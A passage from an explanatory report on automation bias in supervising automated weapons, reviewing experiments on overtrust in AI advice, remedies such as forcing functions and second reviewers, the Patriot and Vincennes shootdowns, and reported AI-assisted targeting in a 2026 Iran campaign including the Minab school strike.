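Judging before hearing the AI's advice did not protect people from overtrusting it in a harsher experiment, reported by Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. Participants saw eight images for 650 milliseconds each, half marked as enemies and half as civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and participants said which it had been. A humanoid robot, either in the room or on a screen, then agreed or disagreed at random. Participants answered again and decided whether to fire a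 missile.

In the first experiment, the 135 participants reversed their identification in 58.3% of the cases where the robot disagreed. Their first answers were right 72.1% of the time, but after a disagreement their accuracy fell to 53.8%, close to chance. Participants said they took the task seriously, and the researchers had reminded them that mistakes could kill children.

This looks far worse than the aircraft results partly because of how the rates are calculated. Random advice contradicts a person in half of all rounds, so a 23% switching rate across all rounds means the public switched in about 46% of disagreements. The equivalent figure for cadets, from the same tables, is about 28%.

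The other important difference is that Holbrook and colleagues took the marked image away, so participants could compare the robot's opinion only with their memory, in which they rated their confidence at about 55 out of 100. In the easier aircraft rounds, the cadets could match the visible features against the guide. An operator whose screen keeps only the label "hostile" is like Holbrook's participants, while one who can replay the track is closer to the cadets.

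Choosing whether to fire served as one more confirmation, but it did not bring people back to their first judgement. In 61.9% of disagreements, their choice to fire or hold fire contradicted their original identification, slightly more often than they had reversed the identification itself.

### Whether experts do better on their own work

Many experiments on AI advice use crowd workers, who take small online jobs for pay. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) reviewed studies of software that explains its recommendations. Nine studies found evidence of automation bias, and four did not. All four had tested experts on tasks that fitted their jobs. Of the nine, five had used crowd workers, and the three that tested experts on realistic tasks found much weaker evidence.

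The studies suggest that many lay participants had no reason to check carefully. This is plausible, since a crowd worker who spends two minutes on a case earns less per hour than one who accepts the advice in ten seconds. But a dozen or so studies are too few to separate motivation from skill, and results from medicine are less reassuring.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all right, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Even for very experienced readers, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

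Experience gave better protection in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, where nine readers looked for bulging arteries in brain scans. When the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated 23.3% of the scans as unremarkable, compared with 63.3% without the AI. The most experienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable with or without the AI. But each reader saw only ten such scans, which gave 30 readings per group.

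General training about AI seems to be a weaker defence. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial, tested 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. After adjustment, those who received wrong recommendations in three of six cases scored 14 percentage points lower than those who received no wrong ones. The physicians could choose whether to consult the AI, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% did.

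Lay samples therefore probably exaggerate how often a motivated specialist would follow bad advice, but the problem is real. A newly trained air-defence operator may be closer to the inexperienced radiologist than to the veteran. Advice in these experiments was also wrong in a quarter to a half of the cases that counted, far more often than any force would tolerate. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation-bias errors when a system is constantly accurate than when its accuracy varies. Operators might therefore check each shot by a good weapon less carefully than participants checked the flawed advice in the laboratory.

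### Judging first, waiting and asking for advice

Psychologists use the term "cognitive forcing function" for a step that interrupts a quick answer and makes a person reason. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested several of these with 199 online participants. They looked at photos of meals and had to pick and replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

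Some participants immediately saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation, in a few cases with a note about the AI's uncertainty. Others worked with one of three forcing functions: they answered before seeing the suggestion and could then revise, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or they had to click to see it. The table gives averages for the two types of display and results for people who had no AI.

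| Measure | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forcing functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient picked, all cases | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient picked when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| "I found this task difficult" (1 to 5) | 3.66 | 2.86 | 2.84 |
| "The system was complex" (1 to 5) | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

When people were forced to think, their success rate on cases the AI got wrong more than tripled, but they still did much worse than people who had no AI. Overall accuracy didn't change. Participants didn't find the task harder, but they found the system more complex. People also tended to trust and like a display more when they did badly on the AI's mistakes, so an operator survey is a poor way to choose between displays. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) also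 notes that the strictest forcing functions tend to be the most frustrating, and that too much friction can add to cognitive load.

If forcing functions helped when the AI was wrong but left overall accuracy unchanged, they must have lowered accuracy when it was right. The averages imply that people with forcing functions picked the right ingredient in about 67% of those cases, against 72% with the ordinary display. The gap is small and uncertain, but if these figures are right and all errors count equally, forcing functions improve accuracy only when the AI is wrong in more than about a fifth of cases. The error rate for routine interceptions should be far lower than that. The rate for referrals might be that high, because the machine refers the cases where its confidence is lowest, so a forcing function is better suited to referrals than to every approval. The threshold also changes if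 a wrongful attack counts for much more than a miss.

The three forcing functions did not differ reliably from one another. That matters for a weapon because they take very different amounts of time. A 30-second wait would use up the command-post operator's entire deadline, while pressing a button to reveal the advice takes about a second. Answering before seeing the advice takes as long as the judgement itself, around 12 seconds per contact in the radar experiments described earlier, but an operator who would have judged the case anyway loses only the time for the extra button press.

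In searches for rare targets, a compulsory delay before answering has failed to stop people missing them, although there is a reasonable theory for why extra time should help. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020) treats overreliance as anchoring, in which people start from the machine's answer and adjust too little, and it cites evidence that time pressure and cognitive load reduce the adjustment further. A delay should therefore let people adjust more, but only if they use it to think.

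Hurried people may also use advice differently. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) points out that accepting a correct recommendation saves time, and that giving advice up front speeds up answers but may make them less accurate. A rule that hides the advice until the operator has answered loses that time in every case, including the many in which the machine was right.

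### Explanations, evidence and checklists

Evidence is mixed on whether explanations help people check a system's advice. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians answered, saw a language model's answer, and then saw its reasoning. The reasoning did not reduce the effect of the model's biased answers. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. It also reports that people defer more as advice becomes harder to verify. For a weapons operator, a fluent written explanation adds reading and may not make the track easier to check.

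Showing people the evidence without the AI's judgement worked better in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), which studied people checking facts with an AI assistant in cases where the AI was unsure. When people saw only evidence and search results, their accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% if the AI's hidden judgement was right. If it was wrong, their accuracy did not change reliably (61.5% without help, 64.0% with it). Other forms of help, which could include the AI's judgement, gave no overall gain because they raised accuracy most when the judgement was right and lowered it most when it was wrong.

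This is one of the few remedies that reduced one kind of error without increasing the other, and it removes something from the screen instead of adding to it. In the command post, it would mean showing the track's path, its speed and the nearby flight corridors without a flashing "engage". The result comes from written sources and may not fully apply to radar evidence, which takes skill to read. An operator with four seconds left may also need the label.

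A different kind of cue helped physicians decide which recommendations to check. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, randomly assigned 72 physicians to see a chatbot's recommendations either alone or with both the chatbot's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic light for each case, based on how three other AI models rated the recommendation. Physicians who saw the additions scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), but the trial can't show how much each addition contributed. A traffic light takes almost no time to read, but it helps only if the other models don't make the same mistake as the chatbot.

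There is less evidence on checklists. Medicine and aviation have long used them as forcing functions, but none of these experiments compares a checklist with no checklist for approving a machine's advice. *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) found that in AI-assisted hiring, how intensively people verified the advice affected the quality of their decisions, but a ticked box does not show how intensively someone verified it.

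Two other studies suggest that the wording of the items matters. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), reviewers checked court cases against a list of legal requirements, with an AI recommendation on each. They caught most of the wrong recommendations but followed some, and the gains from correct recommendations outweighed the losses from wrong ones. Unassisted people did worse than the AI on every requirement, so reviewers had a lot to gain from following it.

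*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) had people answer parts of a problem without seeing the AI's answers. Showing people the AI's leading answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 points when the AI was right but gave no reliable gain when it was wrong. That imbalance did not appear when people answered parts of the problem themselves. "Is the track descending towards the runway?" is this type of question because the operator has to look at the track to answer it, whereas "Target verified: yes/no" only asks the operator to agree with a conclusion already on the screen.

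### Planted test cases

The remedies described so far apply to advice that a person sees. Errors of omission need a different approach, because people find it hard to keep looking for something that almost never appears. In searches of X-ray images and similar displays, the rarer the target, the more often people miss it. Researchers have tried showing searchers which areas they had not looked at, splitting the display in two, and filming people as they worked, but none of these reduced the effect.

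Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested whether planting known targets helps people find real ones. They had 102 students search for a letter T among 11 or 12 L-like shapes, with a T in one display out of ten. Adding 50 test displays with feedback to 250 real ones made the students find more of the real targets, without a rise in false alarms. The students took about 2.99 seconds to clear an empty display instead of 2.76, so each search was barely slower, but they had a fifth more displays to examine, which raised their task load.

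When students searched for two different letters, the cases that researchers planted helped them mainly with the letter that appeared most often in those cases. Eye tracking showed that the students directed their attention more quickly to shapes that resembled the planted targets, but did not inspect more items. Testing a battery's crew only with fake cruise missiles might therefore make them better at spotting cruise missiles but no better at spotting aircraft in distress.

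Airports already use a similar method, in which screening software inserts stored images of guns and bombs into X-rays of passengers' bags. According to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, this gives screeners feedback on their performance that real threats are too rare to provide. For a weapons crew, planted cases could include wrong recommendations as well as unflagged targets. They would measure scrutiny in the real workplace, which no laboratory study can do. But an operator might take a real missile for a test, or fire a real interceptor at a false track, so planted cases are much safer in training simulators or at a console that cannot fire.

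### A second reviewer

If one person finds 70% of targets, two people working independently should find 91% between them (1 − 0.3²). Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, uses this calculation to explain why many industries ask for a second check, then tests whether the second person really checks. The worry is social loafing, the tendency to make less effort when someone else shares the task.

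Participants searched simulated mammograms for rare targets, either alone or as the first or second of two inspectors. When the second inspector could not see the first one's marks, both inspectors searched longer than people working alone and found more targets, but raised more false alarms. When the second inspector could see the marks, the second inspector searched for significantly less time, found about as many targets as the first and raised fewer false alarms. Pairs still found more targets than single inspectors in both arrangements.

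Simultaneous supervision has produced worse results. Cymek describes two aviation studies in which two-person teams caught no more autopilot failures than one person. In simulated chemical plants, people cross-checked an automated system less when they had a partner, and in one experiment the pair together checked no more than one person alone. Two operators watching the same air picture are more like these teams than like the mammogram readers.

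A second reviewer also doubles the staff time for each case and helps less than the formula suggests if both people see the same false track. To get most of the benefit in 30 seconds, both would have to judge the referral at the same time on separate screens, without seeing each other's answer, and the battery would need a rule for handling disagreements.

### Clicks and scrutiny

The checks that changed people's judgement mostly required something a person could not supply without looking at the case. Examples are an answer given before the advice appears, a reply to a factual question about the track, and a second verdict from someone who has not seen the first, though none of these is foolproof. A person can click a "confirm" box after the recommendation, or add a second signature after seeing the first, without looking at the case. The second signer may catch some false alarms, but both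 steps take seconds and bring very little benefit.

For the command post, the easiest improvement is probably to open the referral with the evidence alone and show the software's classification only after the operator has pressed "missile", "aircraft" or "can't tell". This would add perhaps two seconds, though nobody seems to have tested it with a weapons crew against a real deadline. It would also record the operator's first answer separately from the final one, so an investigator could see whether the operator had reached the conclusion before seeing the software's. Investigators can't tell this from a log of approvals.

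## What air-defence accidents show about supervising automation

Several air-defence crews have faced real danger, which experiments cannot recreate, and investigators have reconstructed what the crews saw on their screens, what they checked and how much time they had. These inquiries are strong evidence of how a handover can fail but poor evidence of how often it does, because nobody investigates the times when the same crew, screen and procedure worked.

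### A silent aircraft over Kuwait

Early on 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot crew in Kuwait faced nearly the same decision as the invented operator in the command post. A track was heading straight for them. It did not reply to an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) query, the signal that asks an aircraft to identify itself. The radar display marked it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, so the crew had reason to think they were the target. They fired and destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado that was descending towards its base, killing its pilot and navigator.

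The Patriot crew followed the rules of engagement for self-defence, according to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the RAF's inquiry. They had to verify that the track was a missile but had few means of doing so. Patriot's software classified tracks by flight path and other features, using criteria broad enough to cover anti-radiation missiles from around the world. The board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

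The software already counted a missing IFF reply as a sign of a missile, so an unanswered query gave the crew little independent confirmation of the classification. The board concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The battery also lacked the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. The board counted the missing codes as a contributory factor, although an IFF set without power might not have answered in any mode.

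The crew had no wider picture of the airspace to use as an independent check. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay at a nearby battery. The board thought a better picture would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF.

It is less clear whether they had time to ask. The board says they had about one minute to decide, while Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, says they had under ten seconds. The board's estimate is probably more reliable, because it had the aircraft's data recorder and witness statements from both countries. John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, led its work on the accidents, but he mentions his figure only in passing, in a remark about ballistic missiles.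 They might have had time for a relayed radio call in a minute, but hardly in ten seconds.

The board also found that if the crew had waited a little longer before firing, the software would probably have reclassified the track as the Tornado's path changed. Waiting would therefore have given the crew new evidence as well as time to think. But a crew that believes a missile is coming at its radar cannot wait long, and the Army had trained this crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

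### "Bring your launchers to ready"

After the Tornado shootdown, Patriot units left the system in automatic mode, which is a veto mode, but put the launchers on standby so that nothing could fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready. This improvised safeguard in effect added an approval step. According to Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, commanders apparently wanted a "second look" before each engagement.

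On 2 April a US Navy pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died under this arrangement. By Hawley's account, the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, an error later attributed to electromagnetic interference. The tactical director at battalion headquarters gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired by itself. The interceptor's seeker searched for the missile but found White's F/A-18 instead, and the interceptor destroyed it.

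The order passed control from people to the machine without anyone noticing. The director either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot under pressure. A prompt might have prevented the launch if it had appeared before any launcher changed state and warned that a track was waiting and that "ready" would mean "fire". Hawley does not say how many seconds the director had, but such a prompt takes very few to read.

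The crews also had no independent evidence that the missile was real. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports the military's conclusion that operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the F/A-18 for a missile. If the same interference or a shared track misled all three, a radio call to the neighbouring battery might only have reinforced the mistake.

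Some crews had already seen false tracks. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of failures, reproduces the account of a reporter who spent time with a Patriot battery. According to the reporter, the operators sometimes saw incoming ballistic missiles that did not exist, and wondered which ones were real.

The accounts of White's death do not fully agree. The military concluded that crews misidentified the F/A-18 itself, whereas Hawley describes a false track and an aircraft that happened to be nearby. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that soldiers violated standard launch procedures, but the public summary of the investigation did not explain how. Hawley maintains that both crews did what the Army had trained them to do. An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the interceptor in flight, but Hawley considers that judgement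 hindsight.

### Two friendly aircraft in eleven engagements

American Patriot units fired in 11 engagements during the invasion, nine against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft. The often-quoted friendly-fire rate of 18% comes from these counts, but it is a poor guide to the risk in the next engagement. Even if the 11 were a random sample, the long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 52%.

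The error rate also depends on whether wrongful shootdowns are measured as a share of engagements or of friendly flights. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, compares the nine enemy missiles with some 41,000 coalition flights, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for each missile. Two wrongful shootdowns in 41,000 flights is about one in 20,000. When nearly everything in the sky is friendly, even very rare errors can make up a large share of engagements.

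The Defense Science Board concluded that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for the 2003 Iraq war, and it recommended giving operators more control. It also warned that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes of each accident. The recommendation is therefore an expert judgement about a pattern, and the inquiries had not tested it.

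### Why the crews trusted the system

Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, asked the Army Research Laboratory to explain the accidents. Hawley recalls in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) that Vane complained of a lack of vigilance and an "unwarranted trust in automation". In an email, Vane described the operator's job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

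The laboratory's team read the inquiry documents, interviewed people who knew the system and watched crews train. They traced the problem to decisions others had made years earlier. Designers had automated what they could and left the rest to operators, without establishing whether people could do it. Operational tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified tracks. The developers did not fully fix this, and the Army relied on crews to catch the errors without training them to expect them.

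Training consisted largely of routine drills. An Army board of inquiry criticised "rote drills" that took the place of high-level judgement. Hawley adds that crews who were good at the drills believed they were ready for combat. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. It had cut both training and the experience level of Patriot crews after the system's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War.

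Hawley concludes that an automated weapon with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". For example, the crew that shot down the Tornado decided to launch, so a person was in the loop, but they followed the symbol on the screen. In Douer and Meyer's terms, a crew that always follows the symbol has a share in the outcome close to zero.

This diagnosis is a judgement based on documents, interviews and observation, and nobody measured how much the 2003 crews relied on the software. It does fit the experimental evidence of automation bias. Hawley had also warned of these problems in an unpublished 1992 paper, so the diagnosis is less likely to be hindsight, though the main evidence for this early warning is Hawley's own account.

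*Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) defines "positive human control" as making firing decisions through conscious problem solving, not uncritical acceptance of the system's recommendation. Hawley saw officials apply a much looser test, treating the requirement as met by little more than "a warm body at the system's control station".

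Better training may not be enough. By 2017 Hawley was no longer sure what "adequately trained" meant for this work, because people are poor at staying vigilant through long quiet periods and then stepping in correctly. If Hawley is right, a protocol should not depend on an operator noticing an unflagged error after hours of watching.

### What changed, and with what result

The Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, first barred the batteries from firing, even in self-defence, without specific permission from an Air Force controller. This added a check by a second person outside the battery, but ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to ask permission. Hawley says the rule in effect took Patriot out of the fight. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles that Patriot had to stop, so the war did not show how much the rule would have weakened missile defence.

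The Army later replaced the improvised use of standby with Weapon Safe, a feature that requires operators to consent explicitly to each engagement. This removes the ambiguity that led to the missile launch against the F/A-18. It would not have saved the Tornado, because the operators who fired on it did consent to the engagement.

Another change gave the battalion a coordination centre with a larger team and more information, on the reasoning that two people in a van could no longer run the battle. The Army tested it in 2006 along with new software. Hawley reports that shootdowns of friendly aircraft, and the conditions that lead to them, were "still all-too-frequent" in the test, but gives no counts. The crews had completed their training events without reaching the required performance, so the result could be due to weak design, weak preparation or both.

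Training improved less than equipment. Hawley's team demonstrated a successful course built on deliberate practice with expert instructors. Units could then acquire the extra training equipment, but Armed Forces Journal reports little follow-up on the teaching method, which the team considered more important. In 2017, Hawley wrote that incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in operational tests, especially when events departed from the script. This discouraging observation is the closest thing to a measured result, but it doesn't include incident rates from before and after the changes.

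The RAF commander who reviewed the British inquiry instead recommended that every aircraft complete an IFF check with a control authority after take-off, and that cockpits display a warning for every kind of IFF failure. Both measures would reveal a transponder that wasn't responding long before a missile crew had to decide what the lack of response meant, without giving the crew more to do in the last minute before deciding whether to fire.

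### Choosing the degree of automation

Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a Cold War system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where few friendly aircraft fly. Patriot operates in much more crowded air, yet Hawley describes the mode as mostly all or nothing, with few points where an operator can influence an engagement. In *The Human Side of Automation*, Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005) classify switching to this mode as trading control to the computer, and note that the main question in any such trade is when to hand control over and when to take it back.

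The Navy's Aegis system, which defends ships, lets a crew make that choice in smaller steps. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes sets of rules, called doctrines, that sailors can switch on separately or together:

- Some query tracks within a chosen area and label them as friendly, unknown or hostile.
- Auto SM picks out threats and tells a person to engage them.
- Auto-Special fires at anything that meets set conditions unless a person stops it.

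A captain could set a standing authorisation that changes with the ship's surroundings, permitting more automation far out at sea than beside a civilian air route.

The hardware may matter less than how each service used it. According to CSET's comparison, Patriot also has manual, semi-automatic and automatic settings, but Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default. The Navy had several trained sailors identify a track, which they could do by hand even when the system was in an autonomous mode.

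This does not show that Aegis is safer than Patriot. Ships and land batteries face different threats, and Navy crews have also shot down the wrong aircraft. Fabey reports in *Investigation continues into friendly fire shoot-down of F/A-18 Super Hornet* that the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea in December 2024, in an apparent case of friendly fire. Both aviators ejected safely. An earlier Aegis accident killed far more people than the two Patriot accidents.

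### USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, a shared military and civilian airfield. Seven minutes later the ship shot it down, killing about 290 people. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) could compare the ship's data tapes with what its crew remembered and reported.

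| | Recorded by the ship's system | Reported by the crew |
|---|---|---|
| Height at launch | About 12,950 feet, climbing | 7,800 feet, descending |
| Speed | 385 knots | 445 knots |
| IFF reply | Mode III, which civilian aircraft use | Also Mode II, linked to Iranian F-14 fighters |
| Route | Inside the airway, about 3.4 nautical miles off centre | Veering into an attack position |

The false Mode II reading probably came from the equipment. An operator selected the airliner as it took off, but the IFF set kept querying the area around the airfield for almost 90 seconds as the airliner flew away. A reply from a military aircraft on the ground could therefore have appeared to come from the airliner. After the reading was reported, the sailor who relayed tactical information was convinced that the aircraft was an F-14. Investigators suggest that stress led this sailor to unconsciously distort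 later readings to fit the expected attack, a process they call "scenario fulfillment".

The captain had to verify that the aircraft was hostile, and learned of the possible threat about three minutes and 40 seconds before deciding to fire. The captain spent most of that time dealing with the gunboats and a jammed gun. The ship's large screens could not show altitude, so the captain relied on the air-warfare officer, who passed on the shouted reports of a descent without checking them. A readout directly in front of that officer showed the correct altitude. An experienced coordinator might have provided a second check, but the captain had moved the usual coordinator to another post and an inexperienced officer had taken over.

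One officer called out that the track might be a commercial aircraft, and the captain raised a hand in acknowledgement. The admiral commanding the task force approved the attack on condition that the ship first warn the aircraft, but had no live data link to verify the identification, so this second approval rested entirely on the crew's label. The airliner did not answer the radio warnings, probably because its busy pilots were not monitoring the distress frequency, and the captain took the silence as evidence of hostility.

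The case is strong evidence that more human involvement is not always safer. The data was accurate at first, but it reached the captain through several people, each of whom could add an error or pass one on. The investigators believed that a captain who had relied only on the ship's system might not have fired.

The accident doesn't show that the machine should have decided. The Department of Defense report states explicitly that Aegis could not identify types of aircraft, although CSET states that it identified this one as civilian. The system recorded a climb and a civilian code, which a military aircraft could also use. The crew had first labelled the track "unknown, assumed enemy", so an automatic rule that fired on approaching tracks with that label would also have destroyed the airliner.

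USS Sides, about 18 miles away, tracked the same aircraft, and its captain judged it no threat. Two of his sailors thought the aircraft was carrying pilgrims. The comparison with Vincennes is rough, because Sides was not fighting gunboats and the aircraft was not heading towards it, so its crew was calmer and had an easier judgement to make. The Sides crew's view does not seem to have reached Vincennes.

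Even with second-by-second recordings, senior officers disagreed about what a correct altitude report would have changed. General George Crist, who headed Central Command, thought the false report of a descent might have been decisive. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it probably was not, because the aircraft had left a military airfield, was flying straight at the ship and did not answer. Investigators can establish that a check was missing, but they cannot test what would have happened in those seven minutes if it had been in place.

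The investigators recommended that the Navy consider two modest technical changes, showing altitude on the large screens and making the IFF query follow the selected track. Neither would add a step for the crew. Crowe argued that nobody can double-check every item in battle, but that an officer should confirm a report that changes the crew's understanding of the situation just as the captain is about to fire. On the Vincennes, an officer could have done this by looking once at the readout.

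## What reports from current wars show about human checks

Investigators of the Vincennes accident could compare the ship's data tapes with the crew's memories. Nobody outside the armed forces can make that comparison for the recent fighting in Iran, Gaza and Ukraine. The public evidence is official statements, testimony from named people, and press reports that often rely on unnamed sources. The press reports contain most of the detail but are the hardest to verify.

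In Iran and Gaza, software helped people choose targets, and people ordered the attacks. Much of the software in these reports therefore does not meet the definition of an autonomous weapon system. But someone who approves a target suggested by software faces the same problem as an operator in approval mode, though they usually have more time.

### Machine-assisted targeting in Iran

The United States and Israel began striking Iran on 28 February 2026. American planners used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that puts satellite images, drone video and other intelligence on one map. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, computer-vision models mark a possible target with a yellow box, and human analysts are responsible for validating the label. A user can then select the target, compare the available weapons and order the strike from the same screen.

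At the time, Maven also used Anthropic's language model Claude. The Decoder reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but Defense One (2026) cautions that the model is only one part of a larger system.

The Washington Post (2026) reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said humans make the final decisions and AI turns work that took hours or days into seconds. His statement doesn't establish how long anyone spends on a decision. CSIS says Maven can speed up targeting "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but gives no error rates to support this.

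A 2024 report cited by Military Times suggests that the analysts' check matters. In it, Maven correctly recognised objects in images about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. The software has changed a lot since then, and recognising objects is only one part of choosing a target.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Other counts range from 156 to at least 175.

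The school's block also contained buildings used by the navy of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, which Just Security describes as a lawful target. Amnesty International found that guided weapons struck the school directly, along with 12 structures in the adjacent compound. This makes a stray missile unlikely and suggests a mistake in choosing the target.

Official information is scarce. Cooper testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). AP (2026) noted in July that the government had not directly accepted blame. The Pentagon had not published its investigation by 23 October, and EconoTimes cites a Bloomberg report that senior officials planned to delay its release until after the November elections.

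The best-supported account of the cause comes from the press. In March, officials told several news organisations that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible. The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) cites two of them. The New York Times and The Washington Post also reported that outdated target data was the probable cause. These reports support one another, though some may come from the same officials.

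The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst flagged changes at the site in 2019, but used a tool that was not linked to the official target database. The military therefore had the information needed to prevent the strike, but kept it where the people reviewing the target would not see it.

AI's role in the strike is less certain. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, relies on former military officials and people familiar with the campaign, who said the compound had probably been on a target list that Central Command had compiled over decades. Reviewers would normally have looked at it again 24 to 48 hours before the strike. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, but a reviewer would have noticed these changes only by comparing the images with older ones. The sources described usual practice and did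 not know whether anyone had requested a closer review.

Bloomberg later reported that Maven had a larger role. According to EconoTimes' summary, people involved in the internal review said that Maven had recommended the site as a target for the first day, and that some Central Command personnel had trusted its recommendations too much. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* cites New York Times reporting that the strike did not necessarily involve Maven's Claude-powered tools. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision, but this was his own assessment, not evidence from the inquiry.

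These accounts are compatible. People failed to correct the label, the software passed it on, and other people may have treated the software's recommendation as further evidence that the label was right. The Patriot crew in Kuwait faced a similar risk with the missing IFF reply. If Bloomberg's sources are right, Minab involved automation bias, but nobody has published what the reviewers saw on their screens or how long they looked at it.

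Bloomberg reported that civilian-harm specialists did not assess the site before the strike, and linked this partly to staff cuts. ProPublica reported that Central Command had cut its civilian-harm team from ten people to one person, then refilled "a handful" of the posts for the Iran campaign.

The Minab strike shows the risk of moving checks away from the moment of attack, because even the verification of a fixed target can go out of date. Five more seconds for the person who launched the missile would probably have made no difference, but ten minutes with recent satellite images, or an internet search, might have prevented the strike. Albergotti cites a Reuters report that the school appeared in Iranian business listings.

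Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to the system, according to The Yeshiva World's summary of Bloomberg's reporting. Maven can now reassess the underlying intelligence and flag inconsistencies, and the military has strengthened its procedures for refreshing planned targets. These changes could catch an outdated label without adding much work for reviewers. But Maven cannot correct the military's authoritative databases, and reviewers who trusted its recommendations too much might also assume a target is sound because Maven raised no warning.

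*UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reports that the UN mission found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the strikes on the school and on a sports facility were both war crimes. This is a lower standard than a criminal court would apply. Press accounts describe the violation differently. *U.S. May Have Committed War Crimes in Iran, U.N. Report Says* (Jeyaretnam, 2026) refers to "indiscriminate attacks", while EconoTimes quotes the crime of making a civilian object the object of an attack. Human Rights Watch had already argued in March, in *Iran* (2026), that using outdated intelligence was a failure to take all feasible precautions.

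### Targets per day and minutes per target

On 16 September 2026 the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission of the US House of Representatives held a hearing on military AI. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses said human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions. The hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, 2026), lists five witnesses from advocacy groups, research institutes and a university. They gave informed opinions, not an inside account of the Iran campaign, but published figures allow a rough test of their concern about the pace of targeting.

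CSIS reports that Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, an average of about 342 a day.

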